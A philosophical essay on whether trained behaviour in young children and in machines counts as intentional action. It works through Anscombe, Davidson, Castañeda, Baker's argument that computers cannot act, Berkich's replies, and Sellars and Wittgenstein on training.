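# Trained behaviour, intention and intentional action in children and artificial systems

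## Purposive behaviour, intentional action and intention

Philosophy of action studies how the things people do differ from the things that merely happen to them, and how the things they do on purpose differ from the other things they do. Much of its modern form goes back to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which begins with three uses of the idea of intention: acting intentionally, acting with a further intention, and expressing an intention for the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats the unity of these three as the main problem for any theory of intention.

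Adults behave purposively, act intentionally and form intentions, and most theories start from adults. Young children are a harder case because they seem to acquire these capacities at different times. A child learns to wave goodbye or hand over a toy on request well before she can say, or perhaps think, "I shall do this". It is hard to tell whether she is already acting on purpose, partly because ordinary talk blurs several distinctions. The same question arises about artificial systems, which also acquire purposive behaviour through training.

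### A child learns to wave

Suppose a father lifts his small daughter's hand, moves it from side to side and praises her whenever visitors leave. After some weeks she raises the hand herself when someone puts on a coat, and the family praises her. Months later, while her grandmother is still drinking her tea, the girl says, "I'm going to wave."

At the start the child does nothing, since her father moves her hand. A reflex is a step closer to purposive behaviour because the movement comes from her own body, as when a door slams and her arms fly out. Anscombe identifies a class of involuntary movements that includes the muscle spasm people sometimes have as they fall asleep. The sleeper knows without looking that her leg jerked, but she doesn't know in the same direct way what made it jerk. The border between reflexes and purposive behaviour is not perfectly sharp. A blink protects the eye,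 and natural selection presumably kept it for that reason. But the child's experience of the results of blinking doesn't explain why she blinks, whereas the results of her earlier waves help explain why she waves now.

Her wave at the sight of a coat is therefore purposive behaviour, because it occurs as a result of its tendency to bring about a certain result, whether or not she thinks about that result. In learning theory, the praise is reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely in similar circumstances. Even adults seem to act purposefully at times with no purpose in mind, and O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, gives the example of someone who whistles while working. A sunflower that follows the sun and a heat-seeking missile both have goals of a sort, and Levy (2024), in *The Priority of Intentional Action*, uses them to show that having such goals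 does not make something an agent. The trained toddler falls somewhere between the missile and the whistler. Philosophers have said less about such intermediate cases than one would hope. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, attributes this to their habit of taking human intentional action as the model, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler.

O'Brien partly fills this gap by setting out several conditions. An intentional agent can get around obstacles, revise its information when things change, and hold back a desire without being forced to by its surroundings. A bee that keeps flying at nectar behind an impassable barrier fails the first condition. O'Brien also describes a hungry child who reaches for an apple and stops when her friend frowns. She might stop because she has been conditioned to respond to frowns, or because she thinks the apple belongs to her friend.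 A bystander couldn't tell which from watching her, and the toddler's wave presents the same difficulty.

An intentional action is something a person does on purpose. Anscombe's test is whether the question "Why?", asked to learn the agent's reason, applies to the action. It does not apply if the person answers "I didn't know I was doing that." It still applies if the answer is "For no particular reason", so a man who doodles for no particular reason is doodling on purpose. The toddler cannot at first answer any such question, but this does not show that she has no intentions. Anscombe allows, in a passage that Richter (2020) discusses in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, that animals can have intentions although they have no distinct way of expressing them. A cat stalking a bird has an intention, but its movements do not express it, any more than a stalling car expresses the fact that it is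 about to stop. Aucouturier (2021) explains that Anscombe is disagreeing with Wittgenstein here. Anscombe holds that emotions have a natural expression, whereas the expression of intention is always a matter of convention, which mostly means language. So in the months before her announcement, the girl may have had intentions and no means of voicing them, or she may have had no intentions.

Saying what one is going to do does not always express an intention. "I'm going to sneeze" has the same grammar as an expression of intention, but it is an estimate of the future. Anscombe distinguishes the two by whether the speaker could justify the statement with reasons for acting or with evidence that the event will happen.

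If the girl is waving on purpose, many philosophers would say she has an intention in action, the intention with which she is acting, present while the action goes on. This requires no forethought, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example: "I can wave my arm intentionally without planning in advance." John Searle distinguished this from a prior intention, which exists before the action. The announcement over the teacups is the natural place to look for a prior intention. On Michael Bratman's account, the most developed account of prior intention, such an intention settles what to do, resists reconsideration, and gives the agent a fixed point around which to plan other things. A girl who says "I'm going to wave" and then wanders off after the cat, with no sign of having abandoned a plan, may not have had an intention of that kind, since a passing urge would explain her words.

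Her sentence contains "I", which matters to some theories. A first-person intention is one whose content the agent would express as "I shall do A", thinking of herself as herself. The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda held that all intending takes this form. Having such an intention is different from having the concept of intending, which is the ability to recognise or think of someone, oneself included, as intending something. A child can have a fever without having the concept of a fever, and she likewise seems able to intend to wave without being able to think of anyone as intending anything. The claim that nobody can intend without the concept would need an argument.

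### One action under several descriptions

Whether the wave is intentional depends on how one describes it. Anscombe made this point, and the American philosopher Donald Davidson supplied a well-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells. A man flips a switch, turning on the light and unknowingly alerting a burglar. On Davidson's view, he has performed one action with three descriptions. The action is intentional under the descriptions "flipping the switch" and "turning on the light", but unintentional under "alerting the burglar".

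The toddler's wave likewise has several true descriptions: she is moving her hand, getting a smile out of her grandmother, saying goodbye, and behaving politely. It might be intentional under the first two and not under the others. She may not yet grasp the point of saying goodbye, and her behaviour may fit that social practice only because her parents praised what fitted it. Wilfrid Sellars calls behaviour "pattern-governed" when it shows a pattern because training selected it, and not because anyone producing it intends the pattern. People who disagree about whether the trained child waves on purpose may have different descriptions in mind.

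Because one action can be described in several ways, a person may also do something intentionally without intending to do it. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man works a pump that sends poisoned water into a house. Suppose he knows about the poison but does not care, and pumps only because it is his job. Anscombe holds that he does not poison the inhabitants intentionally, because "I was only doing my job" is not one of the replies that mark an action as intentional under that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intention takes the opposite view, that he poisons them intentionally although he never intended to. If that is right, it refutes what Bratman calls the Simple View, the thesis that doing something intentionally always requires an intention to do that very thing. But the man does intend to pump water into the house, so the case does not show that a creature with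 no intentions could act intentionally.

### The standard story and its rival

Most philosophers of action accept some version of the standard story, on which an action is intentional because the right mental states cause it in the right way. Its modern form comes from a 1963 essay that opens Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In that essay, the states are a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve it. Suppose Larry goes to the barber, wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda and believing he can get both there. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but he may have gone only for the haircut. Davidson argued that the difference must lie in which pair caused him to go. The qualification "in the right way" is needed to exclude cases such as Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows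 that letting go would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers have not agreed on what the right way is. Later versions add an intention between the belief and desire and the movement, because people want many things they never set about getting. Davidson had expected to explain intending through acting with an intention, but he later came to think that intending was the more basic notion.

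The main rival view takes acting as basic and explains intention in terms of it. Anscombe denies that to call an action intentional is to mention some extra feature it has at the time. In her example of a man pumping water, the pumping is intentional because its descriptions form an order, which his answers to "Why?" bring out. He is moving his arm because he is working the pump, and working the pump because he is filling the cistern. Michael Thompson builds on this. He holds that the basic way to explain an action is to cite another action that it is part of, and that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however slightly. People say "she is visiting the zoo next Thursday" long before she has left the house, which gives the idea some support. The view has trouble with intentions that call for no steps yet, such as an intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. Mistakes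 are perhaps a worse problem. A woman who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turning still has that intention, though she is not obviously on her way to fulfilling it. Thompson's defenders can loosen what counts as being on the way, but this makes it less clear what the theory rules out.

An observer of the toddler would look for different things on the two views, and training alone guarantees neither. On the standard story, the observer would ask whether the girl wants the smile, believes that waving will get it, and waves because of that desire and belief. A rival theorist would ask whether the wave is part of something larger that she is doing, so that "she is raising her hand because she is saying goodbye" is true in the sense that gives her reason for raising it.

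### Order, concepts and status

Evidence about children bears on three claims that are easy to confuse. The order claim is that trained activity comes before intentions in an individual's life, so the girl waves for a while before she intends anything. The concept claim is that the concept of acting intentionally comes before the concept of intending. The status claim is that trained activity is itself intentional, so the girl is waving on purpose when she waves at the coat.

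"Before" can mean two things in the concept claim. Children might acquire one concept earlier than the other, or one might be conceptually prior. On Levy's account, C is conceptually prior to D if being able to recognise D depends on being able to recognise C, and not the other way round. Levy argues from earlier acquisition to conceptual priority, but accepts that the first does not guarantee the second, since a child could rebuild an early concept out of later ones, or the two could be independent. Neither kind of priority settles what intentional action consists in. People could recognise water long before they had any idea of hydrogen, even though hydrogen is part of water. A defender of the standard story could therefore grant the concept claim and still hold that every intentional action is a movement with an intention behind it.

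Each of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. In a first example, a girl might wave purely out of habit, so that seeing coats makes her wave whatever waving now brings her. She has no intentions until much later, and when she comes to understand other people, she grasps both acting on purpose and intending at the same moment. Only the order claim is true of her.

Suppose instead that the girl has intentions from early on. Her waving is still a habit, but she reached for her bottle on purpose before anyone trained her to do anything. She also learns to tell when people are acting on purpose well before she can think of anyone as intending to do something they have not yet begun, and the later ability depends on the earlier one. In this case, the concept claim is true, and the order and status claims are false.

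The status claim holds alone if the child waves on purpose, with an intention in action, from her first unaided wave, and again acquires the two concepts together. In that case, her trained waving is intentional but never came before her intentions.

Although these claims are logically independent, not every theory can accept every combination of them. On the later versions of the standard story, an intentional action must be caused by an intention, so waving that comes before all intentions cannot be intentional. Anyone who accepts those versions must therefore reject either the order claim or the status claim. Davidson's original version requires only a belief and a desire, so it allows intentional action before intention, but Levy quotes him as holding that intentional action cannot emerge before belief and desire. If intending is being under way with an action, as Thompson holds, then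 a girl who is waving intentionally is thereby intending to wave, and there is no earlier period in which she waved intentionally without intending to.

Much of the conflict between the order claim and the status claim goes away once the order claim specifies which intentions it is about. Trained waving could come long before the girl has any prior intention, or any intention she would express with "I", even if every wave has its intention in action. This version of the order claim is compatible with the status claim on either theory. It is also easier to test, because an intention in action is hard to tell apart from the action itself, whereas the girl can state a prior intention to wave before she raises her hand.

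## The argument that intending requires first-person thought

If Castañeda was right that all intending requires first-person thought, a child who cannot yet think of herself as herself has no intentions, however purposeful her behaviour looks. The same would hold for animals and machines. In 1981 the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker used his account to argue that computers cannot act.

### Intending as endorsing a thought

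On Castañeda's account, to intend to do A is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do A". The person need not be thinking this at the time, so a man can intend to catch a train while he chats to a friend on the way to the station.

"I shall do A" here expresses an intention, not a prediction. Kapitan (1984), in *Castañeda's Dystopia*, contrasts "I am running", which expresses a proposition, with "I shall run", which expresses what Castañeda called a practition. The two have the same subject and predicate but join them differently. In the proposition the subject does A, and in the practition the subject is *to do* A. Castañeda called practitions legitimate or non-legitimate rather than true or false, depending roughly on whether the action fits the ends of the people concerned and the facts of their situation.

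Bratman (1999), in *Castañeda's Theory of Thought and Action*, explains that Castañeda took believing and intending to be the same attitude, endorsement, with different contents, rather than two attitudes to the same content. To believe that it will rain is to endorse the proposition that it will rain, and to intend to run is to endorse "I to run", which Castañeda calls a practition. Commands are also practitions, but their subject is usually someone else. Without the "I", the practition would not be an intention, so on this account intending requires first-person thought.

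On this account, a toddler who intends to do something must have a thought about herself as herself and take her practition to be legitimate. This sounds like a lot to ask, but the account does not require her to talk. Kapitan notes that taking something to be legitimate can be an implicit assumption, which she need not be able to put into words.

### Why a name cannot replace "I"

Suppose the girl is called Anna and thinks "Anna shall wave". Castañeda would deny that this thought is an intention, even though she is Anna. His reason concerns indexicals, words such as "I" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them and when.

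The best-known illustration is in Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". No name or description can replace "I" in this explanation. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". If he had believed he was de Gaulle, "De Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it equally well.

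Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, gives the example of Oedipus, who orders a search for the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. In her second example, a millionaire named J. Johnson loses his memory and ends up on a sheep farm. He reads about the missing J. Johnson and believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Later he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. Castañeda called the "he himself" in such reports a quasi-indicator, a word that shows that the person whose thought we are reporting would have used "I".

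These stories show that thinking about someone who happens to be oneself is different from thinking about oneself as oneself. But Oedipus and Johnson can make their mistakes only because each has two ways of thinking about the same person. An infant who has no name or description for herself can't make this kind of mistake, but that doesn't show that she avoids it by thinking "I".

Perry did not draw that conclusion either. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) complains that readers took him to be positing an inner "I" or "now" in the agent's mind. He had called the word's role in an explanation essential. If Jane dashes out of her office saying that the meeting starts now, the word "now" lets her office-mate understand why she is dashing, but Jane herself may need no such inner word. Similarly, when Perry sees a waiter put a full mug of beer in front of him, he can reach for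 it without representing whose arm he is moving, because his eyes give him information about things near his own body and his arm is attached to that body. Millikan (1990), in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, similarly argues that agents do not in general have to take account of the relation between an indexical and its referent in order to act.

### Baker's three premises

Baker's argument is short:

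1. An agent must be able to formulate intentions.
2. Nothing can formulate intentions without an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines have no irreducible first-person perspective.

Baker concludes that machines are not agents. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, points out that this is weaker than the claim in Baker's title, that computers *can't* act. To support that claim, Baker needs to show that machines necessarily lack the first-person perspective, not just that the machines of 1981 lacked it.

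Baker treats the first premise as a definition and bases the second on Castañeda. If Jones intends to go home, his thought connects going home with himself, conceived as himself, and not merely with someone who is in fact Jones. Baker answers the apparent exception "Jake intends for Dan to go home" by saying that, so far as this is an intention at all, Jake intends that he himself do something to get Dan home, such as telling him to go. She also holds that intentions depend on first-person beliefs. For example, Woodrow Wilson could intend to make the world safe for democracy only if he believed that he himself was in a position to influence other nations.

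Most of the paper defends the third premise. Baker argues that a program transforms input by rules, and that no rules lead from facts about a person to the thought "that's me". Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he had killed Laius. Every inference to a first-person belief seems to need another first-person belief among its premises, so nobody could reach their first one by inference.

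Baker argues that better hardware would not help, because a computer's "I" is only another name for the computer. When Smith complains of heartburn, she can be wrong about whether it is heartburn but not about whose it is. A computer, by contrast, could answer every third-person question about itself correctly and still answer questions that call for "I" as if it were a different computer. Baker compares a computer that prints "I" to a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me", and she would presumably have said the same of a language model's fluent self-reports.

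The paper hardly mentions children. In a footnote, Baker requires only that an agent not believe that her future is already fixed. She avoids the stronger requirement that the agent believe the outcome is within her power, because we want to attribute intentions to young children who may lack the concept of causality. She does not ask whether those children think of themselves as "I", or how they would come to do so.

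Baker discusses training only in connection with chimpanzees. Some experiments suggest that people can train them to recognise themselves, and she finds it plausible that such animals have a rudimentary self-consciousness. She says that dogs and chimpanzees do things intentionally, in a sense she takes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, although they cannot entertain propositions and so cannot formulate the thoughts that full agency requires.

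This concession weakens Baker's argument for her conclusion that machines "cannot engage in intentional behavior of any kind". If a dog can do things intentionally without formulating intentions, a machine's inability to formulate intentions does not support that conclusion. She would also have to show that machines cannot think even as dogs do, but she sets that issue aside early in the paper to give machines the benefit of the doubt.

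### Does an agent need intentions?

The first premise concerns what an agent is *able* to do. An adult who plans her holidays satisfies it, even if she scratches her ear without any kind of "I shall". So the premise could be true even if some intentional actions do not require a first-person intention. It is also unclear what the premise implies about toddlers, since a child may be unable to form an intention now but able to learn to.

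Larry Hauser raises a different difficulty, which starts from John Searle's distinction between raising one's arm and one's arm merely going up. Searle said that in the first case an intention to raise the arm causes the movement. Hauser observes that a robot raising its arm differs in a similar way from a robot whose arm somebody lifts. He argues that either the robot has intentions or intention is not what separates acts from movements. The same choice arises for the girl whose father lifts her hand and who later lifts it herself.

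I doubt that this would have troubled Baker much.

A plant closing its leaves is different from somebody folding them, but nobody concludes that the plant closes them on purpose. Even if intention does not distinguish what a thing does from what happens to it, it may still distinguish intentional action from other purposive behaviour.

### Berkich's replies

Berkich accepts that nobody knows how to build a self-conscious machine. He mainly disputes the second premise, because he thinks Castañeda's account is too demanding even for people.

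He begins with Davidson's original version of the standard story, which requires only that a suitable desire and belief cause the action in the right way, and does not mention "I". But this version covers only acting with an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Davidson's early view, the phrase "the intention with which" does not refer to a state of the agent. The account therefore does not cover prior intentions, and a defender of Castañeda could still insist that the girl who announces a wave over the teacups needs an "I". It is also of limited use for arguing that animals act with intentions, since, as Berkich notes, Davidson denied that they have beliefs.

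Baker could reply that the belief still requires first-person thought, because the agent must believe "by doing A, *I* will do B". Berkich answers by distinguishing *de dicto* from *de re* belief. A *de dicto* belief is belief in a complete thought, expressed in a particular way, while a *de re* belief is about a certain thing, however the believer thinks of it. An agent might believe, of the creature that is in fact itself, that doing A will bring about B, without thinking of it as "I". Berkich says this requires only self-representation, which is much easier to achieve than self-consciousness.

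Perry had already described a case that counts against this reply. Suppose the supermarket has mirrors at the ends of the aisle. Perry sees a man with a torn sack in one of them, does not recognise himself, and thinks "he is making a mess". He now has a *de re* belief about himself, but it makes him speed up to catch the man. Kapitan (2012) quotes a similar story about the physicist Ernst Mach, who got into an omnibus after a tiring night on a train and thought how shabby the man entering at the other end looked, before realising that he was looking into a mirror. A belief that merely happens to be about oneself does not guide action in the right way.

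Berkich's own remark that "I simply believe that A-ing B's, so I A" suggests a better answer. On this view, the belief guides the agent's behaviour because it is hers, much as the sight of the mug guides Perry's arm. The belief does not represent her. For example, a toddler who sees a nearby cup and reaches for it does not have to work out who will do the reaching.

Berkich's last reply is that first-person thought would take too long in an emergency. If Thog the caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" before climbing, the tiger would probably eat him. This is less damaging than it looks, because Castañeda's intentions are dispositional and Thog need not recite anything. But if nothing has to go through Thog's mind, his climbing fits "I shall climb this tree" no better than it fits "tiger, so up the tree". An adult might settle the matter by telling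 us what he had in mind, but a child without language can't, so Castañeda's defenders need some other reason to think that the child's state contains an "I".

### Programming and learning

In the second half of his paper, Berkich discusses the premise about machines. He compares Baker's idea of programming to a wind-up toy car whose route is set by the notches on a plastic disk. Whoever cuts the notches determines where the car goes. If all machines were like that, a machine could have only the information its programmer supplied.

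Berkich describes several ways machines differ from the car. A machine with sensors can pick up information that nobody gave it in advance, as if the car had an echo-locator and its disk cut new notches when it met an obstacle. A machine can learn by trial and error, as if the car adjusted its notches depending on whether it was getting closer to a goal. Programs can also evolve by mutation and selection, or write other programs. Berkich quotes Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Turing anticipated the objection that a machine's rules of operation cannot change, and answered that learning changes only less ambitious rules that hold temporarily.

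Berkich uses the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity as his example of a real machine. Mission control chose their destinations, but the rovers mapped the ground, compared possible routes for obstacles and slopes, and selected one. Berkich calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort", and he concedes that showing a computer can have beliefs and desires takes further argument.

These examples refute the claim that a machine has only the information its programmer gave it. They do not show that any machine has a first-person perspective, and Berkich does not say they do. Baker could also point out that a learning machine still follows the rules by which it learns.

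Her argument from Oedipus shows that nobody can *infer* a first-person belief from third-person facts alone, but it does not rule out learning to have one. Children acquire their first "I" thoughts without such an inference. The learning process in a child's brain need not be a derivation from premises about the child. Facts about inference cannot settle whether something similar is possible in a machine.

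Baker's evidence from language is also weaker than she supposed. She holds that machines have nothing corresponding to the difference between self-consciousness and consciousness of someone who is in fact oneself. But a warehouse robot might receive a message that unit 7 is leaking oil and go looking for unit 7, with no record that it is unit 7 itself. It would stop only when its own oil gauge dropped. The robot has two ways of registering the same leak, and only one of them makes it stop, as with Perry and the sugar. Baker could fairly answer that the robot is not self-conscious, but she would need to base this on something other than how pronouns are used.

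### Baker's later view

In later work Baker divided the first-person perspective into a rudimentary stage and a robust stage. *Human Persons as Social Entities* describes the rudimentary stage as a nonconceptual capacity for intentional behaviour, which requires consciousness and intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things. Human infants and many other mammals have this capacity. The robust stage is the ability to conceive of oneself as oneself, which a person usually acquires as she learns a language. Berkich quotes an example from Baker's 2013 book, in which a dog wants a bone and digs where it buried one. The dog is at the centre of its own world but has no concept of itself.

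In *Beyond the Cartesian Self*, Baker argues that the robust stage depends on other people. To think "I wish I had more toys", a child needs the concept of a toy as well as a concept of herself. To have the concept of a toy, she must be able to misapply it, and Baker thinks this requires a public language and people who correct her. A mother who says "That's not a toy" when her daughter picks up a vase helps to supply what the thought requires. So correction by adults helps to produce first-person thought, a possibility that the 1981 paper does not discuss.

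Baker's example of a child at the robust stage is her two-year-old niece, who saw a cousin taking things from her toybox and shouted "Dammit, Donald, mine!" This is doubtful evidence. Baker says that people typically show the robust perspective with a first-person clause inside a first-person sentence, as in "I'm glad that I am here", and "Mine!" has no such clause. A child might also shout it because shouting it has tended to get toys back.

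This revision undercuts most of the 1981 argument. If infants and dogs behave intentionally without conceiving of themselves as themselves, then intentional behaviour does not require the thought "I shall do A". The second premise remains plausible for deliberation and for intentions that a person would express with "I". The old case against machines is also weaker, because it relied on their inability to think of themselves as "I". Baker could still exclude machines from the rudimentary stage if they lack consciousness, but that would be a new argument. She could not exclude them for being made of the wrong material, since she allows that a person's body could be silicon.

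Berkich complains that she never explains how a child gets from one stage to the other. But the two stages are consistent with the order claim when it is limited to intentions that a child would express with "I", and they allow the child's earlier actions to be intentional.

### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

Anscombe ties intentional action to the first person in another way. She holds that someone who is doing something intentionally knows, without observation, that she is doing it. A woman writing a letter knows what she is doing without watching her hand, whereas an onlooker has to watch. The sleeper whose leg jerks also knows about the movement without looking, so this kind of knowledge is not confined to intentional action. But the letter-writer's knowledge is also practical, which means that it helps to make what is happening the action it is, as well as recording it. The Stanford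 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes practical knowledge as the basis of the main rival to the standard story.

Castañeda requires the thought "I shall do A", whereas Anscombe requires knowledge that the agent could express as "I am doing A". Anscombe allows that animals have intentions, so she cannot mean that every agent must have the words to express this knowledge.

Davidson's carbon copier is the standard counterexample. A man presses hard as he writes on the top sheet of a stack, trying to make ten legible copies. He does not know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson thinks that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally, although he does not know it.

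One reply is to weaken the requirement, so that the agent need only know what he is doing under some description. The man does, because he knows that he is writing and pressing hard. Davidson accepted this weaker requirement, but it no longer explains why making ten copies should count as intentional.

A more ambitious reply draws on a point Thompson emphasises, that an action takes time and can be under way before it has succeeded. A man who needs ten copies would normally check the last sheet and go over the letters again if they were faint. He can then know that he is making ten copies even while the tenth sheet is blank, just as a builder can know that he is building a house that has no roof yet. If the man has only one attempt and no way of checking, his success looks more like luck, and it is less obvious that he makes the tenth copy intentionally. Davidson's defenders can answer that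 people do difficult things on purpose without being sure of success, as when a basketball player sinks a long shot.

The copier knows what he is trying to do and doubts only whether it is working, whereas the waving girl may have no idea of saying goodbye. His case therefore gives no reason to think that she is saying goodbye on purpose, though she might still know, without looking, that she is waving.

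## How training shapes behaviour the learner does not intend

Anna's father taught her to wave without explaining it. Learning theorists can describe how she learned without mentioning anything she intended. Philosophers disagree about whether such a description could be complete and, if so, what it would show.

### Reinforcement step by step

Before the training, when a visitor puts on a coat, Anna may stare, hide behind a chair or lift an arm. Her family smiles at some of these responses and ignores the others. If smiles reinforce her behaviour, the responses her family smiled at become more likely the next time she sees a coat. Her arm movements also vary, and her parents can gradually turn a vague lift of the arm into a wave by praising only the movements that look more like one.

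*Functional equation modeling of adaptive operant-control systems via Matkowski fixed point theory* recounts the psychologist B. F. Skinner's wartime project of training pigeons to guide missiles. He used a technique he called shaping. He gave a bird food when it came close to the behaviour he wanted, and became stricter about what earned the food as the bird improved. The training began with a dot on a translucent screen. Skinner wanted the pigeons to guide missiles, but they didn't need any idea of a missile to do what he trained them to do.

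In the 1950s Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller gave a simple mathematical rule for this kind of learning. Let p be the probability that Anna waves when she sees a coat, and let a be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she learns from one reward. Each time she waves and gets praise, the probability changes as follows:

new p = p + a(1 − p)

The term 1 − p is the gap between the present probability and certainty, and each reward closes a fixed fraction, a, of it. If a is 0.2 and p starts at 0.1, the gap is 0.9, and the first reward raises p by a fifth of that, 0.18, to 0.28. The next two rewarded waves raise it to 0.42 and 0.54, and after ten it is about 0.90. Each reward adds less than the one before, and p never reaches 1.

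The early stages are slow because Anna has to wave before anyone can reward her for it. If p stays the same when she doesn't wave, she will need ten departures on average to produce her first wave, and about sixteen to produce her first three. The need for a first wave may be why her father started by moving her hand for her, although the rule does not cover movements that he makes.

*Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* uses another version, in which an outcome is satisfying only if it exceeds some reference level, and a disappointing outcome makes the response less likely. *Behavioral flexibility* describes a rule under which responses compete, so rewarding one reduces the relative strength of the others. Praising Anna for waving would then make her less likely to hide behind the chair, even if nobody scolded her for hiding. The rule also gives each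 response its own learning rate, because some are easier to train than others.

None of these rules has a term for an intention. The Bush-Mosteller rule contains the probability of a response and a learning rate, and both could have the same values whether a girl waves to get a smile or her arm simply goes up when she sees a coat. The rules also have no term for saying goodbye, a description of the wave that comes from the people who trained her.

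### Sellars's regress

Wilfrid Sellars wanted an account of this kind because he was trying to explain how anyone learns a first language. He took up the problem in "Some Reflections on Language Games", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* dates to 1954.

If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, nobody could learn a first language. To obey a rule, a person must do what it requires because she understands that it requires it. But to understand the rule that one should call red things "red", a child would already need a language in which she could think about red things and about words. That language would have its own rules, so she would need another language to understand those, and so on.

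Training can make a child's speech fit the rules of a language without the child understanding them. Sellars called such behaviour pattern-governed, and placed it between obeying a rule and merely happening to conform to it. Happening to conform is not enough, since a person whose noises fitted the rules of English by luck would not be speaking English. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) compares pattern-governed behaviour to the dances of bees, which fit a pattern because of natural selection. Training selects the child's behaviour in a similar way, so the fit is no accident in either case, and the bee doesn't need to understand a rule either.

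A child's trainers do understand the rule, however, and Sellars explains their part by distinguishing two kinds of rule. An ought-to-do rule prescribes how an agent should act, for example that she should keep her promises. An ought-to-be rule prescribes how things should be. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, repeats two of Sellars's examples, that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour and that people ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. A clock can't act, and feeling sympathy is not an action, but clocks and feelings can still meet or fail to meet such rules.

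An ought-to-be rule gives the people responsible something to do. If the clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, its keeper ought to wind it. If children ought to wave when visitors leave, Anna's parents ought to praise her when she does. In Sellars's words, "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's." So her parents' intention, rather than her own, helps to explain why Anna waves at departing visitors. They can have that intention because they already speak a language, so the regress does not start again with them.

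The account of training leaves a question about the first speakers, who had no trainers. The example of the bees suggests that natural selection could have produced patterns for them to build on. It is harder to say how anyone first came to understand a rule, and the account doesn't explain this.

Sellars holds that pattern-governed behaviour continues into adulthood. He imagines Jones, who thinks "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men", and Smith, who reasons that since he is entitled to the first statement he is entitled to the second, and then states it. Only Jones is inferring one from the other, while Smith is working out what he may say. Jones learned to infer through training, and inferring remains pattern-governed in the adult. The same is true of seeing that something is red. A person can decide to look in the next room, but she can't decide to take it that there is a burglar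 in there.

Sellars's claim that pattern-governed behaviour is "as such not an action" puts Anna's early wave in the same class as much of what goes on in an adult's mind. On his view, the lack of an intention to produce a pattern doesn't make behaviour mindless.

### A similar regress for intending

One might try to use the same form of argument to show that children must act purposively before they can intend anything. If learning to intend is something a child does on purpose, and doing something on purpose requires intending to do it, then she would have to intend things before she could learn to intend. To avoid this, her first purposive behaviour would have to come before all her intentions, which is the strongest form of the order claim.

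This regress is much weaker than the one about language, because we can be tempted to think that a child learns the rules of English and then follows them, but hardly anyone supposes that she sets out to learn how to intend. Sellars also gives a reason to reject that supposition. He uses "volition" for a thought such as "I will now raise my hand" that leads straight to the movement, and he denies that having such a thought is an action. Anna could acquire volitions as she acquires other pattern-governed responses, by coming to have the thought in suitable circumstances and to raise her hand after having it. She would not need an earlier intention to have the thought.

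The regress also assumes that children *learn* to intend. Children have to learn English, but they might be born able to intend simple things, such as getting hold of a bottle, or might develop this ability as they mature, as they do with walking. In either case, we would not need training to explain a child's first intention.

Nobody gets her first intention by carrying out an intention to get one. If children have to learn to think "I shall wave", the training that first produces such thoughts can't rely on the child already having them, though it might rely on other intentions, such as an intention to get her mother's attention. The argument therefore supports the claim that training comes before intention, but only for first-person intentions, and only if they are learned.

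Even that limited claim doesn't quite fit Sellars's picture of development. He thinks a child learning descriptive words, logical words and expressions of intention "gropes in all these dimensions simultaneously" and comes to master parts of them together. He warns against thinking that the child builds each kind on the one before, like a layer cake. Anna might therefore master "bye-bye" and "I'm going to wave" at much the same time, even if her hand was moving correctly long before.

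### Wittgenstein on training

Ludwig Wittgenstein also treated training as basic to learning language. Simpson (2013), in *Wittgenstein & Stage-Setting*, points out that Wittgenstein's later work constantly refers to teaching, learning and training, and that this is more than a matter of style. Valeri (2025), in *Bring Me an Apple!*, connects these references to Wittgenstein's remarks about customs, which children learn from adults through training.

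In the *Philosophical Investigations* Wittgenstein imagines a builder whose assistant brings him a slab when he calls "Slab!" The children of this community learn the language by practising it. An adult points to a slab and says the word. The adult can't explain the word, because the child has no other words in which to understand an explanation. This problem resembles Sellars's regress, and so does Wittgenstein's argument about interpreting rules. If a person always had to interpret a rule before she could follow it, she would need a second rule for interpreting the first, a third for interpreting the second, and so on. At some point people must simply go on in the way they have learned.

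Wittgenstein offers less of a theory than Sellars. He doesn't describe a mechanism of reinforcement, or distinguish ought-to-be from ought-to-do rules to separate the learner's role from the teacher's. It is also unclear how much he meant by "training". His German word, *Abrichtung*, normally refers to training animals such as dogs and horses. In the *Brown Book* he says he is using the English word as people use it of animals, and that the methods include example, reward and punishment. The Bush-Mosteller rule fits reward and punishment well enough, but it fits example less well, since a child who learns from an example has to take what the adult is doing as something to copy.

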